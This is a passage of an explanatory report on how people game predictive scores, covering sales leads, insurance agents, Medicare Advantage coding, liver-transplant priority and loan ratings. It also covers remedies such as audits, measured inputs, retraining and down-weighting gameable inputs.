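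The same numbers could arise if all the leads were equally good. Suppose 25% of leads of any kind buy when salespeople pursue them hard, and 2.8% buy when salespeople ignore them. If the team thinks retailers, who make up a tenth of the leads, are the best ones and pursues only them, the overall rate is 5%. The model gives retailers 25% and everyone else 2.8%. Like the self-fulfilling forecasts described earlier, these scores would pass an accuracy check. But the team already pursues only the high-scoring leads, so the data can't show that the ignored leads would have bought just as often if pursued.

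Marketing models avoid much of this problem. When a company mails the same brochure to everyone on a list, it can learn who buys after receiving it. But salespeople choose which leads to take to dinner and which not to call, so a sales model estimates the chance of a sale given how they happened to treat similar leads. The software client used the model despite the warning. Nobody tested whether the model helped, so the case illustrates the error but doesn't prove that the scores were worthless.

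### More insurance sold, to riskier customers

A randomized experiment in China gives the clearest evidence of what scores do to salespeople's effort. *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (Liu, 2024) studied 11,125 agents at a large insurance agency between August and November 2021. The agents share articles and advertisements on the social network WeChat, and the agency's app shows them who opened each one and for how long. A model used these records to estimate each person's intent to buy. Agents whose account number ended in an even digit saw each visitor labeled as high, middle or low intent. The others saw only the raw records, so the two groups had the same underlying information and differed only in whether the model had processed it.

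Agents who saw the scores sold 14% more insurance, measured by premiums, and earned 16% more commission. They spent more of their time on visitors with high scores and sold more to them. Less experienced agents and those with weaker past sales benefited most.

Agents with scores also brought in riskier customers. Insurers call it *adverse selection* when people who expect to claim more buy more cover. Liu measured it by how closely the amount of cover was related to later claims, for the products with claims data, and found a stronger link among customers of the agents with scores. The scores themselves did not predict claims, so the model wasn't simply sending agents to riskier customers. Liu argues that agents who knew whom to sell to spent less effort finding out about customers' health and other risks, which the insurer relies on them to do. These agents also did not steer the riskier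 customers to more expensive products.

The pay rule helps explain this. Agents earn a percentage of the premium when the customer signs and nothing directly for assessing risk carefully, much like the loan officers whose bonuses did not depend on defaults. An agent whose customers claim too often can eventually lose access to an insurer or to the app. The side effect was weaker among agents who sold for only a few insurers and so had more to lose from damaging a relationship with one of them.

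The 14% gain is in premiums, so it overstates the benefit to the insurers, who must also pay the extra claims. The agents' pay did not depend on the score, and the experiment lasted about 100 days, too short to show whether they would learn to manipulate the score. The experiment does show that an accurate score for one part of a job can draw effort away from an unscored part.

### How salespeople respond to predictions

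Salespeople use scores differently, which affects how much a company gains from them. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Su and Arroyo Mera, 2024) summarizes a field experiment by Habel, Alavi and Heinitz that covered 9.7 million transactions. The experiment gave salespeople estimates of which business customers were likely to leave. Whether the estimates helped depended on the customer's risk of leaving and past revenue, and on the salesperson's skill with the technology and attitude toward it. Encouraging realistic expectations about the model's accuracy helped only in some situations.

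The researchers told Su and Arroyo Mera that salespeople often fear such tools will replace them, and that managers need to show consistently that the tools are meant to assist staff, not monitor them. That is hard to do if the same score decides a bonus. Forrester's *The Real Reason Reps Don’t Update Opportunities*, an opinion piece from a market research firm that offers no data, argues that salespeople neglect the database because they get nothing back for accurate entries, and that scores would give them useful advice in return. Tying pay to the score would give salespeople a reason to update their deals, but it would reward favorable entries whether or not they were accurate.

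A badly introduced tool can also reduce sales without any gaming. Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*) ran a field experiment at a large pharmaceutical company. One group of salespeople worked as usual, another got a standard version of an AI tool, and a third got a version fitted to how they preferred to work. According to Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*, meetings and revenue fell with the standard version and rose with the fitted one. The University of Geneva's *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction* attributes the losses to disrupted routines and conflicting roles. The fitted version also came with adjusted training, decision rights and incentives, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the tool's advice and how much from those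 changes.

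## Limiting and checking what staff can enter

Salespeople, loan officers and hospital coders can change a score because they enter data that the model uses. An organization can check those inputs, stop counting them, or replace them with ones that staff can't easily change. None of these remedies protects every input, so it matters which ones staff manipulate next.

### Inputs that staff do not type

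A lender that gets an applicant's debts from a credit bureau and income from payroll records no longer depends on the loan officer for either number. At the European bank that Berg and colleagues studied, the outside credit score hardly changed between an officer's first and last entries. Similarly, a sales team can count the meetings a customer accepted instead of the calls a salesperson logged, because the salesperson would then need the customer's help to inflate the count.

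Hospitals already record many measurements that can serve as inputs. CMS has developed "hybrid" measures of readmission and death that add values such as blood pressure, oxygen level, sodium and creatinine to the usual claims data. These measures use the first values from around the time the patient arrives, so a hospital can't choose the worst reading from the stay. Staff can still slightly affect the value for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, because a blood sample drawn before a dehydrated patient gets fluids will look worse than one drawn after.

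Better clinical inputs can also improve the ranking of patients by risk. Fonarow and colleagues (2012) compared two models for predicting death within 30 days of a stroke, using data on 127,950 Medicare patients at 782 hospitals. The C-statistic was 0.77 with claims data alone and 0.86 after they added the NIH Stroke Scale, a bedside examination of speech, movement and awareness. But clinicians assign the scores on this scale, so a hospital could skew them if a penalty depended on them.

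A cheaper fix is to record whether a patient already had each diagnosis on arrival, which hospitals have had to do on Medicare claims since 2007. Without this mark, a model can't distinguish pneumonia caught in the hospital from pneumonia the patient arrived with. It then predicts more deaths, which makes the hospital's results look better even if the hospital caused the infection. But hospitals enter the mark themselves, so a coder who can't gain by adding a diagnosis may still gain by falsely marking one as present on admission.

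### Livers for the sickest patients

The United States has tested measured inputs on a large scale in its waiting list for liver transplants. Before 2002, a patient's priority depended on broad categories of urgency, which were based partly on doctors' judgments of symptoms such as confusion and fluid in the abdomen. Patients in intensive care could qualify for a higher category, so a transplant center could move a patient up the list by putting them in intensive care. In 2003 three Chicago hospitals paid to settle federal allegations that they had exaggerated patients' conditions to get them livers sooner.

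In February 2002 the national network replaced most of these categories with the MELD score, which estimates the risk of dying within three months from three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43.

Bilirubin rises when the liver fails to clear it, and the INR measures how slowly blood clots. In this original version, any value below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine is capped at 4. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 has a score of 16. Wiesner and colleagues (2003) tested the formula on 3,437 patients on the list. About 6% of those with scores from 10 to 19 died within three months, compared with about 20% of those with scores from 20 to 29. The C-statistic was 0.83, against 0.76 for the older symptom-based score, so in this case the inputs that were harder to game also ranked patients better.

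Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010) used the switch to look for earlier gaming. Once intensive care no longer raised a patient's priority, its use fell most sharply in areas where several transplant centers competed for the same organs. Centers without local rivals have less to gain from exaggeration, so this pattern is hard to explain by a general change in medical practice. The pattern doesn't show which patients had been in intensive care unnecessarily.

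The blood tests miss some risks. A patient with a small liver tumor may have nearly normal results, yet the tumor can grow until a transplant is no longer possible. Centers can therefore request extra points, called an *exception*. The network first gave 24 points to patients with one very small tumor and 29 to those with somewhat larger ones. Cancer patients then received a much larger share of the livers, and pathologists found no cancer in some of the livers removed from these patients. The network cut the points in 2003 and later stopped giving any for the smallest tumors.

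This was mostly a calibration error in the rule, and a center could benefit while following the rule honestly. Requests outside the standard criteria are more open to gaming because a doctor argues for them in writing to a panel of other doctors. Regional panels judged these requests until 2019, when a national review board replaced them, partly because the regions had applied different standards.

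Germany adopted MELD in late 2006. The score's three blood values came from the laboratory, but staff still reported whether a patient was on dialysis, which gave them another way to raise the score. Dialysis artificially lowers creatinine, so the formula gives dialysis patients the maximum creatinine value of 4. For the patient above, reporting dialysis raises the score from 16 to 29 without any change in the blood tests. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that staff at several German centers had reported dialysis that patients never had.

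### Diagnoses that no longer pay

Medicare Advantage is a larger test, because CMS has changed which diagnoses count toward plans' risk scores but kept the incentive to raise those scores. Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a revised payment model, V28, which cut the number of diagnosis codes that raise a payment from about 9,800 to about 7,800, although it sorted them into more groups.

V28 dropped three whole groups: protein-calorie malnutrition, angina, and narrowed leg arteries that cause pain on walking. It also dropped individual codes from groups it kept, such as mild depression and hardening of the aorta, which often turns up on a scan done for another reason. CMS kept other diagnoses but stopped paying more when they were severe. Under the older model, diabetes added 0.105 to a typical older member's score, or 0.302 if the record also listed a chronic complication. V28 adds 0.166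 with or without a complication. At a base rate of $12,000 a year, before other adjustments, the plan no longer receives the extra $2,364 that recording a complication used to bring.

According to MedPAC, CMS removed or constrained diagnosis groups where plans had too much discretion over the diagnosis. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, because a few of the dropped diagnoses identify expensive patients. Suppose 5% of members have severe malnutrition and cost $22,000 a year, while the others cost $10,000. Without the diagnosis, the model predicts the average, $10,600, for everyone. A plan in which 10% of members are malnourished spends an average of $11,200 per member and loses $600 on each. An organization that removes a gameable input has to compare losses like this with the harm the gaming does.

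The revision substantially reduced coding intensity. MedPAC calculated every plan's 2024 scores under both models and found that the gap with traditional Medicare was 8.8 percentage points smaller under V28. Insurers that had coded most heavily lost the most, and those coding below traditional Medicare were hardly affected. The table gives MedPAC's estimates of how much coding raises the plans' scores, in percent.

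| Year | Share of V28 in the payment | Before the 5.9% cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | 17 | 10 |
| 2024 | One third | 14 | 8 |
| 2025 (projected) | Two thirds | 12 | 6 |
| 2026 (projected) | All | 10 | 4 |

The projections assume that each third of the phase-in narrows the gap by 2.9 points and that ordinary growth in coding widens it by 0.7 points a year. But the 8.8 points mostly measure the new formula's effect on existing coding practices. Payments for 2024 use diagnoses from 2023, and CMS finalized V28 only at the end of March 2023, so plans had little time to react.

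V28's gain may erode, as an earlier revision's did. In 2014 CMS introduced a model that, by MedPAC's estimate, narrowed the coding gap by 2 to 2.5 points. After the cut that applied at the time, the plans' scores were about 2% too high in 2016 and 2017, but 10% too high by 2022. If the gap grew again as fast as it did from 2018 to 2022, about 1.75 points a year, V28's gain would be gone in five years. At the slower rate MedPAC assumes, the gain would last more than twelve years.

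Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, expect plans to adapt. They report that companies already sell training, AI tools and coding manuals designed for V28. These offers are evidence of demand but don't show whether the products work, so the first real test will be the scores for 2025 and 2026, when plans knew the new rules while recording diagnoses.

### A flat cut for unequal plans

The 5.9% cut applies to the total, not to individual diagnoses. Congress has required a cut since 2010, and the minimum has been about 5.9% since 2018. An insurer that records hardly more illness than traditional Medicare gets the same percentage cut as one that records far more.

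Suppose two plans have equally healthy members whose true average score is 1.00. The first plan's coding raises its average to 1.02, and the second's raises it to 1.20. After the cut, the scores are 0.96 and 1.13, so Medicare underpays the first plan by 4% and overpays the second by 13%. If CMS raised the cut to 9.9%, the two scores would average 1.00, but the first plan would be underpaid by 8% and the second overpaid by 8%.

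The difference affects which plans members choose. Medicare returns part of the gap between a plan's payment limit and its bid, the price at which it offers to provide standard benefits. The plan spends this *rebate* on extras such as dental care or lower premiums. Johnson (2026), in *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, a presentation to MedPAC's commissioners, compares two plans with the same kind of members and the same bid. The limit is $1,000 a month for an average member, and the rebate is 65% of the difference. With a bid of about $900, the two rebates are

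0.65 × (1,035 − 900) = $88 and 0.65 × (1,085 − 900) = $120.

Heavier coding has raised the second plan's average score from 1.035 to 1.085, which is worth as much to the plan as the 5% bonus for high quality ratings. The first plan may have to charge a premium to offer the same extras. So a plan that codes modestly loses members as well as revenue, which pushes it to code more.

The flat cut also leaves the incentive almost intact, because a plan still keeps 94.1% of the value of each diagnosis it adds. Johnson's presentation includes the option of a tiered cut, which would be larger for insurers that code more heavily. If an insurer's cut rose in step with its own coding, adding a diagnosis would gain it little. But a tiered cut requires an estimate of each insurer's coding intensity, and MedPAC's method assumes that similar people are equally ill. An insurer that attracts sicker members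 would look like a heavy coder and lose money for treating them. Tiers would also give only those insurers just above a threshold a reason to code slightly less.

### Diagnoses found only in chart reviews

When plans review charts to find missing diagnoses, they can submit the results to CMS with or without a link to the visit or hospital stay that each diagnosis came from. If a review is unlinked, CMS can't tell which service produced the diagnosis or whether it qualifies. About 42% of chart reviews were unlinked in MedPAC's 2023 data.

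CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) finalized the rule on April 6. From 2027, diagnoses that come only from unlinked reviews will no longer raise a plan's payment. Ordinary plans have one exception, for members who were with a different Medicare Advantage insurer the year before, because the new insurer may not have the records needed to make the link. Most commenters had opposed a ban without exceptions, and some argued that it would hurt smaller plans and undercount chronic illness. CMS replied that plans must report every service to it anyway, including those that generate no bill, and can attach a diagnosis to that report.

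CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that the rule will lower payments by 1.53%, or 1.78% without the exception. Correa and Patil put the saving at $7.12 billion, based on the original proposal. How much of the saving lasts depends on how many of the unlinked reviews plans can link to a service. In 2023 data, MedPAC found that 80% of unlinked reviews had a matching service on record, and it expects the saving to be far smaller, while CMS found that about 85% of the 88.8 million unlinked reviews had no match.

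MedPAC looked for the same member and the same dates, while CMS also required the same billing provider but allowed the dates to differ by up to three days. If an unlinked review names one practice and the member saw a cardiologist at another that day, MedPAC would count a match and CMS would not. The provider requirement may therefore explain much of the disagreement, though neither analysis tests this. If so, plans could link many reviews only by attaching them to a visit with the wrong doctor. CMS also expects that plans should have reported many of the missing services and still can, since they have until at least January 31, 2028 to submit data for 2027.

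The rule doesn't change the treatment of linked reviews, or of the health assessments that MedPAC has wanted CMS to exclude since 2016. CMS still expects changes in coding and membership to raise the plans' average risk score by 2.5% in 2027, more than the 1.53% the rule takes away. CMS also kept the 5.9% cut and V28 for 2027.

### What an audit can find

Rules about inputs apply to every plan at once, but someone has to read the medical record to determine whether a particular diagnosis is true. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG) audits plans by choosing diagnoses that are often wrong, sampling members who have them, and checking those members' records.

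Audit results depend heavily on which diagnoses the auditors choose. HHS-OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* covers nine high-risk groups at a HumanaChoice plan. The records failed to support the diagnosis in 207 of 270 cases from 2016 and 2017, or 77%, and each unsupported case had cost Medicare about $2,800. HHS-OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Diagnosis Codes* is a broader audit of CarePlus, which Humana also owns. Auditors could not validate 446 of 1,656 condition groups, or 27%, but in 64 of the 446 the patient had a more severe or less severe form of the same disease. Neither percentage is an error rate for all Medicare Advantage plans, and the 77% describes only entries that auditors already suspected.

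In September 2026 HHS-OIG published audits of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin. The two plans overcharged the government by almost $180 million in 2020 and 2021, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). UnitedHealthcare's share was at least $46.9 million, according to *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million* (Cathell, 2026), which leaves roughly $130 million for HumanaChoice. Two weeks later HHS-OIG published another UnitedHealthcare audit, of a Texas plan (*What's New*, 2026). These audits came out about five years after the payments they examined. By then, a manager who added diagnoses in 2020 may have collected several bonuses and changed jobs.

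Some diagnoses can be checked without reading the patient's chart. Acute stroke, for example, almost always puts a patient in a hospital. In May 2026 HHS-OIG looked at members whose doctors had recorded an acute stroke in a year when no hospital record mentioned one. LeadingAge's *HHS OIG Says MA Organizations Overpaid $462M* reports that the diagnosis was unsupported in all 97 sampled cases and that the inspector general estimated overpayments of $462 million for 2021. Many of these errors may be innocent, because a doctor who sees a patient months after a stroke can easily use the code for a new one. CMS could automatically reject such entries before paying, at almost no cost.

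### Whether audits deter

An audit changes what plans record only if it costs them more than they expect to gain. Suppose a plan with 100,000 members submits 2,000 unsupported diagnoses worth $3,000 each, or $6 million in total. Auditors check 200 members at random and find four unsupported diagnoses. If the plan repays only what the auditors found, it loses $12,000. If the auditors *extrapolate*, applying the sample's error rate to the whole plan, it repays the full $6 million.

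Even then, the plan only returns to where it would have been without the false entries. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being audited each year, it still expects to keep $5.4 million. To remove the gain, the government would have to audit every plan or impose penalties on top of repayment. With a one-in-ten chance of an audit, the penalties would have to be nine times the overpayment.

Insurers have therefore fought extrapolation in court. A 2023 rule would have let CMS extrapolate in its own audits, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in September 2025. The dispute over audit methods was still in litigation that December, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025).

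Another part of Medicare provides good evidence that audits deter unnecessary billing. Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* (2024) studied a program that hired private auditors to find unnecessary hospital stays in traditional Medicare. Each dollar spent on monitoring saved the government $24 to $29, mostly from stays that hospitals stopped billing for rather than from money that auditors recovered. Shi found no sign that patients who were not admitted as a result did worse. Hospitals spent more on administration, however, including software to assess whether a stay was necessary.

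Those auditors checked whether care was necessary, and many hospitals expected a visit. Medicare Advantage audits check whether a record supports a code, so a plan can comply by improving the record. Critics accuse HouseCalls, UnitedHealth's home-visit program, of generating diagnoses to raise payments, for example. *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an outside review found support in patients' medical records for almost 97% of the program's diagnoses.

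The consultancy FTI did the review. A company spokesperson told Payer Perspectives, for its article *UHC's HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question*, that FTI, like CMS's own audits, checked whether the codes matched what the visiting clinician had documented, not whether the diagnoses were clinically valid. A critic quoted in the article objects that home visits can pick up conditions that don't matter to anyone's care. The 97% is good evidence that coders copied the notes correctly, but it is weak evidence on whether clinicians upcoded when they wrote the notes, and no evidence on whether accurate diagnoses mattered to care.

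In November 2026 CMS proposed a broad rule against fraud in federal health programs. According to *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026), the rule would require Medicare Advantage plans to report doctors and other providers they suspect of fraud and would add requirements for returning overpayments. CMS estimates that it would save $90 billion over ten years. Plans have much less reason to report a clinic that adds unsupported diagnoses than one that bills them for care nobody received, because the added diagnoses raise the plan's own payment.

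### A second reviewer at the bank

Banks can check a loan before paying it out. Tobias Berg, who co-wrote the study of loan officers' repeated entries, examined such a check in *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015), using about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. Loan officers could approve safer applications themselves, but applications that looked risky on hard information also needed a risk manager's approval. A sharp threshold separated the two groups, and the bank moved it during the study period.

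Berg compared loans just on either side of the threshold, and loans of the same kind before and after it moved. Review by the risk manager cut default rates by more than half. Applicants near the threshold are nearly alike, so the difference should come from the review. But staff can influence which side of the threshold an applicant falls on. If officers improved the entries of doubtful applicants to avoid review, the unreviewed loans would be worse than they look and the review would seem more effective than it is. A lower default rate also doesn't necessarily mean the bank earned more, because a strict reviewer turns down some borrowers who would have repaid.

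Loan officers adjust to being reviewed. Brown, Schaller and colleagues studied 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss retail banks and found that reviewers partly reverse the inflated ratings that officers propose. More experienced officers also inflated the parts of the rating that reviewers were least likely to correct. This is direct evidence that staff learn where checks are weakest and shift their gaming there.

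When reviewers expect inflated ratings, honest officers have a reason to start inflating too. If officers typically propose a rating one notch too good, and reviewers who can't verify the proposal lower it by one notch, an honest officer's client ends up a notch too low and pays too much interest. A reviewer who checks the proposal against a tax return or a credit register can leave an accurate rating alone.

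### Cost, reach and what stays open

| Remedy | Main cost | Reach | What staff can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values for liver priority | Low, since doctors order the tests anyway | Every patient whose risk shows up in the blood | Exception requests, reports of dialysis |
| Dropping or merging diagnoses (V28) | Underpays plans whose members really have the dropped conditions | Every plan at once | Thousands of codes that still pay |
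| Flat 5.9% cut | Underpays plans that code modestly | The average only | Every diagnosis |
| Excluding unlinked chart reviews | Reporting work for plans | Under half of chart reviews | Linked reviews, home assessments |
| Chart audits | Auditors' and plans' time, years of litigation | Sampled plans, several years later | True but trivial diagnoses, the note itself |
| Second reviewer for loans | Staff time on each reviewed loan | Every loan over the threshold, before the bank lends | Facts the reviewer can't verify |

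Controls cheap enough to apply to everyone tend to miss false entries. CMS can change a formula for millions of members at little expense, but a formula can't distinguish a real case of malnutrition from an invented one. A reviewer can, and a bank can afford one for a mortgage, but reviewing every diagnosis of every Medicare member that closely would be too expensive. Automated cross-checks like the one for stroke come closest to being both cheap and able to catch false entries, though they work only when a true entry would also appear in someone else's records.

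Organizations also need to decide which entries to check, based on both the weight the model gives an entry and how easily staff can change it. At the European bank, leaving out a debt was easier than adding income, so more checks on salary certificates would have done little. A routine debt report from a credit register would have stopped staff from leaving out debts.

Auditors who check only the entries they already suspect won't notice when gaming shifts to other entries. If HHS-OIG sampled only its high-risk diagnoses, plans could stop submitting those and add others, and the audits would show improvement while payments stayed too high. Reserving part of each audit for a random sample of all entries guards against this, although the random sample looks less efficient than the targeted one because it finds fewer errors per chart.

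## Retraining, and models built to expect gaming

Limits and checks always leave staff some input they can change. An organization can instead keep the inputs and the stakes as they are and fix the model. It usually does this by *retraining*, which means fitting the model again on data gathered while the earlier version was in use. Less often, it builds a model that allows for gaming from the start.

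### One input, gamed unequally

Suppose a bank scores borrowers on one number that a loan officer reports. Each borrower has a merit, meaning how well they will repay, which the bank learns later. Merit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The officer adds to the true number w, the model's weight on the reported number, times the officer's own tendency to game, which has a variance of s across officers and is unrelated to the borrower's merit. Officers add more when w is larger because each unit they add then moves the score further.

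The score is w times the reported number. The bank can subtract the average amount of gaming, as in the earlier case where every borrower added 500 euros, so only the differences among officers matter. The error, meaning the average squared gap between score and merit, is

(1 − w)² + s·w⁴.

The first term is the merit that the score leaves out when w is below 1. The second term is the gaming, which grows quickly with w because officers add more and the score counts more of what they add. This is a simple case of Frankel and Kartik's model, and with s = 1 it matches their numerical example.

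Nobody gamed the input in the old records, so the best weight was 1 and the expected error was 0. Once officers respond, with s = 1, keeping that weight gives an expected error of 1. The bank would do no worse if it ignored the input and gave every borrower the average score.

### Retraining round by round

After a year, the bank refits the weight using the reports that officers made under the old weight, w. The best weight for those reports is 1/(1 + s·w²), so a weight of 1 leads to 0.5. Officers then game half as much, their reports become more reliable, and the next fit raises the weight to 0.8.

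| Model | Weight | Error on the data used to fit it | Error once officers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| First refit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Second refit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Third refit | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Fourth refit | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| After many refits | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The weight settles at 0.68, the solution of w + w³ = 1. The model is then stable in the sense defined earlier, and retraining has removed about two thirds of the error. But the third refit had a lower error than the final model, so the bank ended up with a higher error by continuing to refit. It had no obvious reason to stop at the third refit, because that model had looked worse than the second on the data used to fit it.

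Retraining doesn't always settle. Close to the stable weight w, each refit multiplies the remaining gap by −2(1 − w). At w = 0.68 that factor is −0.64, so the weight overshoots by less each time. When s is above 4, the stable weight is below 0.5 and the overshoot grows. With s = 9, the stable weight is 0.40, but refitting moves the weight away from it until it alternates between 0.87 and 0.13. At 0.87 the error is 5.2, about five times the error from ignoring the input.

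A larger bonus can push a bank past this limit. In Frankel and Kartik's model, doubling the stakes doubles what each officer adds, which quadruples s. Doubling the bonus at a bank with s = 1 would therefore raise s to exactly 4.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' proof that repeated refitting converges requires three conditions. The loss must be strongly curved, so that a wrong prediction always has a clearly higher loss than the right one. It must also be smooth, so that small changes in the model or the data have only small effects on the fit. Finally, the data must respond only weakly to the model. The number ρ is the strength of that response times the smoothness constant, divided by the curvature. If ρ is below 1, each refit leaves at most a fraction ρ of the distance to the stable model. With ρ = 0.5, at most about 3% of the distance would remain after five refits.

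According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails. Ordinary regression already fails the first. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that squared error is not strongly curved in every individual case. The loan example therefore doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, but it follows the same logic, since retraining settles when the response is weak and doesn't when it is strong.

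Cut-offs break the third condition because a tiny change in a score can cause a large change in what people do. A hospital that gives all its patients the same readmission score can illustrate an example that Farina and Perdomo repeat from Perdomo and colleagues. If the score is above 50%, nurses call everyone and nobody returns. Otherwise, they call nobody and everyone returns. Refitting makes the score alternate between 0% and 100% forever, and no single score is stable. An approval cut-off like the European bank's creates a similar jump.

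Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing at random among several models can restore stability, however people respond. The hospital could use a score of 50% half the time and 51% the other half. Overall, half of its patients would return, and no other score would fit the combined data noticeably better. This stops the swings but doesn't make the forecasts accurate, because each time the hospital uses one of these scores, either everyone returns or nobody does, and the forecast is wrong by about 50 points. A bank that chose its bonus model at random would also have trouble explaining to two officers with identical loans why their pay differs.

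Earlier methods of this kind required an organization to deploy many models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* presents a method that requires fewer. This matters when a model affects pay, because testing one model can take a whole bonus year.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more hopeful result for scores that change outcomes. Suppose a deal's result, measured from the average, is 0.2 times its real quality plus 1.5 times its score, because managers pour support into high-scoring deals. Each refit then multiplies the previous scores by 1.5, so they grow without limit. If the company adds a penalty on large predictions that halves every refitted score, the multiplier falls to 0.75 and the scores settle at 0.4 times quality. They then rank deals correctly, even though the score affects the result far more than quality does.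 Hardt proves that a suitable penalty always achieves this in this kind of model, provided quality has some effect of its own. In the loan example, however, a heavier weight also makes the reported number a poorer guide to merit, an effect that Hardt's basic model does not include.

### Giving the input less weight than it seems to deserve

The stable weight of 0.68 is the best response to the reports officers make when the weight is 0.68. Frankel and Kartik show that a bank can do better by committing in advance to a lower weight. In the example, the best such weight is 0.59, which reduces the error from 0.32 to 0.29.

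The lower weight reduces total error because officers game less. At 0.68 the bank makes the best use of the reports, so all of its error, 0.32, is information loss. Lowering the weight slightly from there adds very little error from underusing the reports, and the drop in gaming reduces information loss by more. At 0.59 information loss is 0.26, and underusing the reports adds only 0.03.

A fixed weight improves on stable retraining by about 9%, which is small compared with the improvement from retraining itself. It helps more when retraining doesn't settle. With s = 9, a fixed weight of one third keeps the error at 0.56 every year, while the refitted model alternates between errors of 0.76 and 5.2. Frankel and Kartik also find that the gain can be very large for some parameter values when the people with the least merit are the best at gaming.

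The advice to give less weight to inputs that people can game reverses in some situations. A heavier weight can be better when an employer values the ability that gaming requires, or wants the extra effort for its own sake, as when a salesperson raises a score by finishing more projects. Gamba and Hennessy find another exception in credit models where a borrower either inflates an input by a fixed amount or leaves it alone. If the input matters enough for repayment, the lender can predict best by posting a weight above the true one, because nearly everyone then inflates by the same amount and the lender can subtract it. An employer could hardly adopt this policy, since it would in effect encourage every loan officer to falsify reports.

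### Why the commitment is hard to keep

With the weight at 0.59, the bank relies on the reports less than their accuracy justifies. An analyst who refits the model on current data will correctly find that 0.74 predicts merit better. If the bank switches to 0.74, the error drops from 0.29 to 0.26 while officers keep reporting as they did before, then rises to 0.37 once they adjust to the new weight. Routine model validation makes this mistake likely, because validators test a model on recent data and treat a weight that is too low for that data as a fault.

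Competition adds to the pressure, because a lender that underuses income data while its rivals use it fully misprices loans and puts itself at a disadvantage. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to end up at the stable weight unless a government or a group of lenders agrees on a lower one. An employer's internal bonus score is a better candidate for a lower weight, because staff respond only to that employer's rule.

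A bank could commit to the lower weight by multiplying every refitted weight by 0.795 before using it. In the example, retraining then settles at 0.59. This works like Hardt's penalty, and it lets analysts refit the model every year without undoing the commitment. The bank still has to know s to choose the multiplier, and it has to keep using the multiplier even when someone shows that the model fits better without it. A law, such as the one that sets the minimum cut for Medicare Advantage, is harder to undo than a bank's own rule.

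Another solution is to hide the inputs from the decision maker. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies a separate body that sees all the inputs and passes on only a combined score, roughly as FICO does for lenders. The lender can't tell which input produced a high score, so it can't restore the weight that the scoring body reduced. The scoring body has to overweight some inputs to compensate for those it underweights, or the lender would notice that the scores are wrong on average and rescale them.

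Showing the lender only the score doesn't help when there is a single input, because anyone who knows the rule can work back from the score to the report. With several inputs, the gain may be slight. In Ball's example, two inputs are equally informative, but people's ability to distort the second varies twice as much. Solving the model gives weights of 0.34 and 0.28 if the lender sees both inputs, and 0.35 and 0.27 if it sees only the score. The error falls from 0.377 to 0.376. The commitment still depends on the scoring body, whose own analysts can see every input.

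### Correcting for gaming before it happens

Retraining corrects for gaming using data from a year or more of bad decisions. Hennessy and Goodhart ask whether a modeler who has only data unaffected by gaming can correct for it in advance. They assume that everyone knows the model and that the modeler knows how difficult each input is to change.

The right correction depends on whether the cost of changing an input depends on the absolute change or the percentage change. Suppose the clean data give the input a weight of 1, and people change it until the cost of one more unit equals its effect on the score. If the cost depends on the absolute change, everyone might add 0.5, and lowering the model's constant is enough. If it depends on the percentage change, people with larger true values add more, so the weight has to fall. With the same cost parameter, a weight of 0.73 leads everyone to inflate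 by about 37%. Since 0.73 × 1.37 is about 1, each score is then about what the true value would have given with a weight of 1.

They also propose a general method for choosing the weight. For each candidate weight, the modeler works out what the people in the clean data would have reported if they had faced it, measures the error on those hypothetical reports, and then picks the weight with the smallest error. In the loan example, this method gives 0.59 without years of retraining.

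Penalties on large weights, which modelers already use to keep a model from fitting noise, also reduce gaming. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a modeler who cares only about accuracy sets the penalty lower than is best for society, because staff and borrowers bear the burden of gaming.

### A field test in Kenya

*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) describes a model of this kind and a test of it on people who could game it. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how each person used the phone. The experiment imitated apps that lend money in Kenya based on phone records. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead.

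In some weeks participants got a flat payment, which showed how they used their phones when their pay didn't depend on it. In other weeks the app paid them for one randomly chosen behavior, such as 12 shillings per incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The size of the response showed how hard that behavior was to game. By these estimates, a reward of one US cent per text produces about 29 extra texts a week, and one cent per outgoing call about 2 extra calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change behavior as someone at the 10th.

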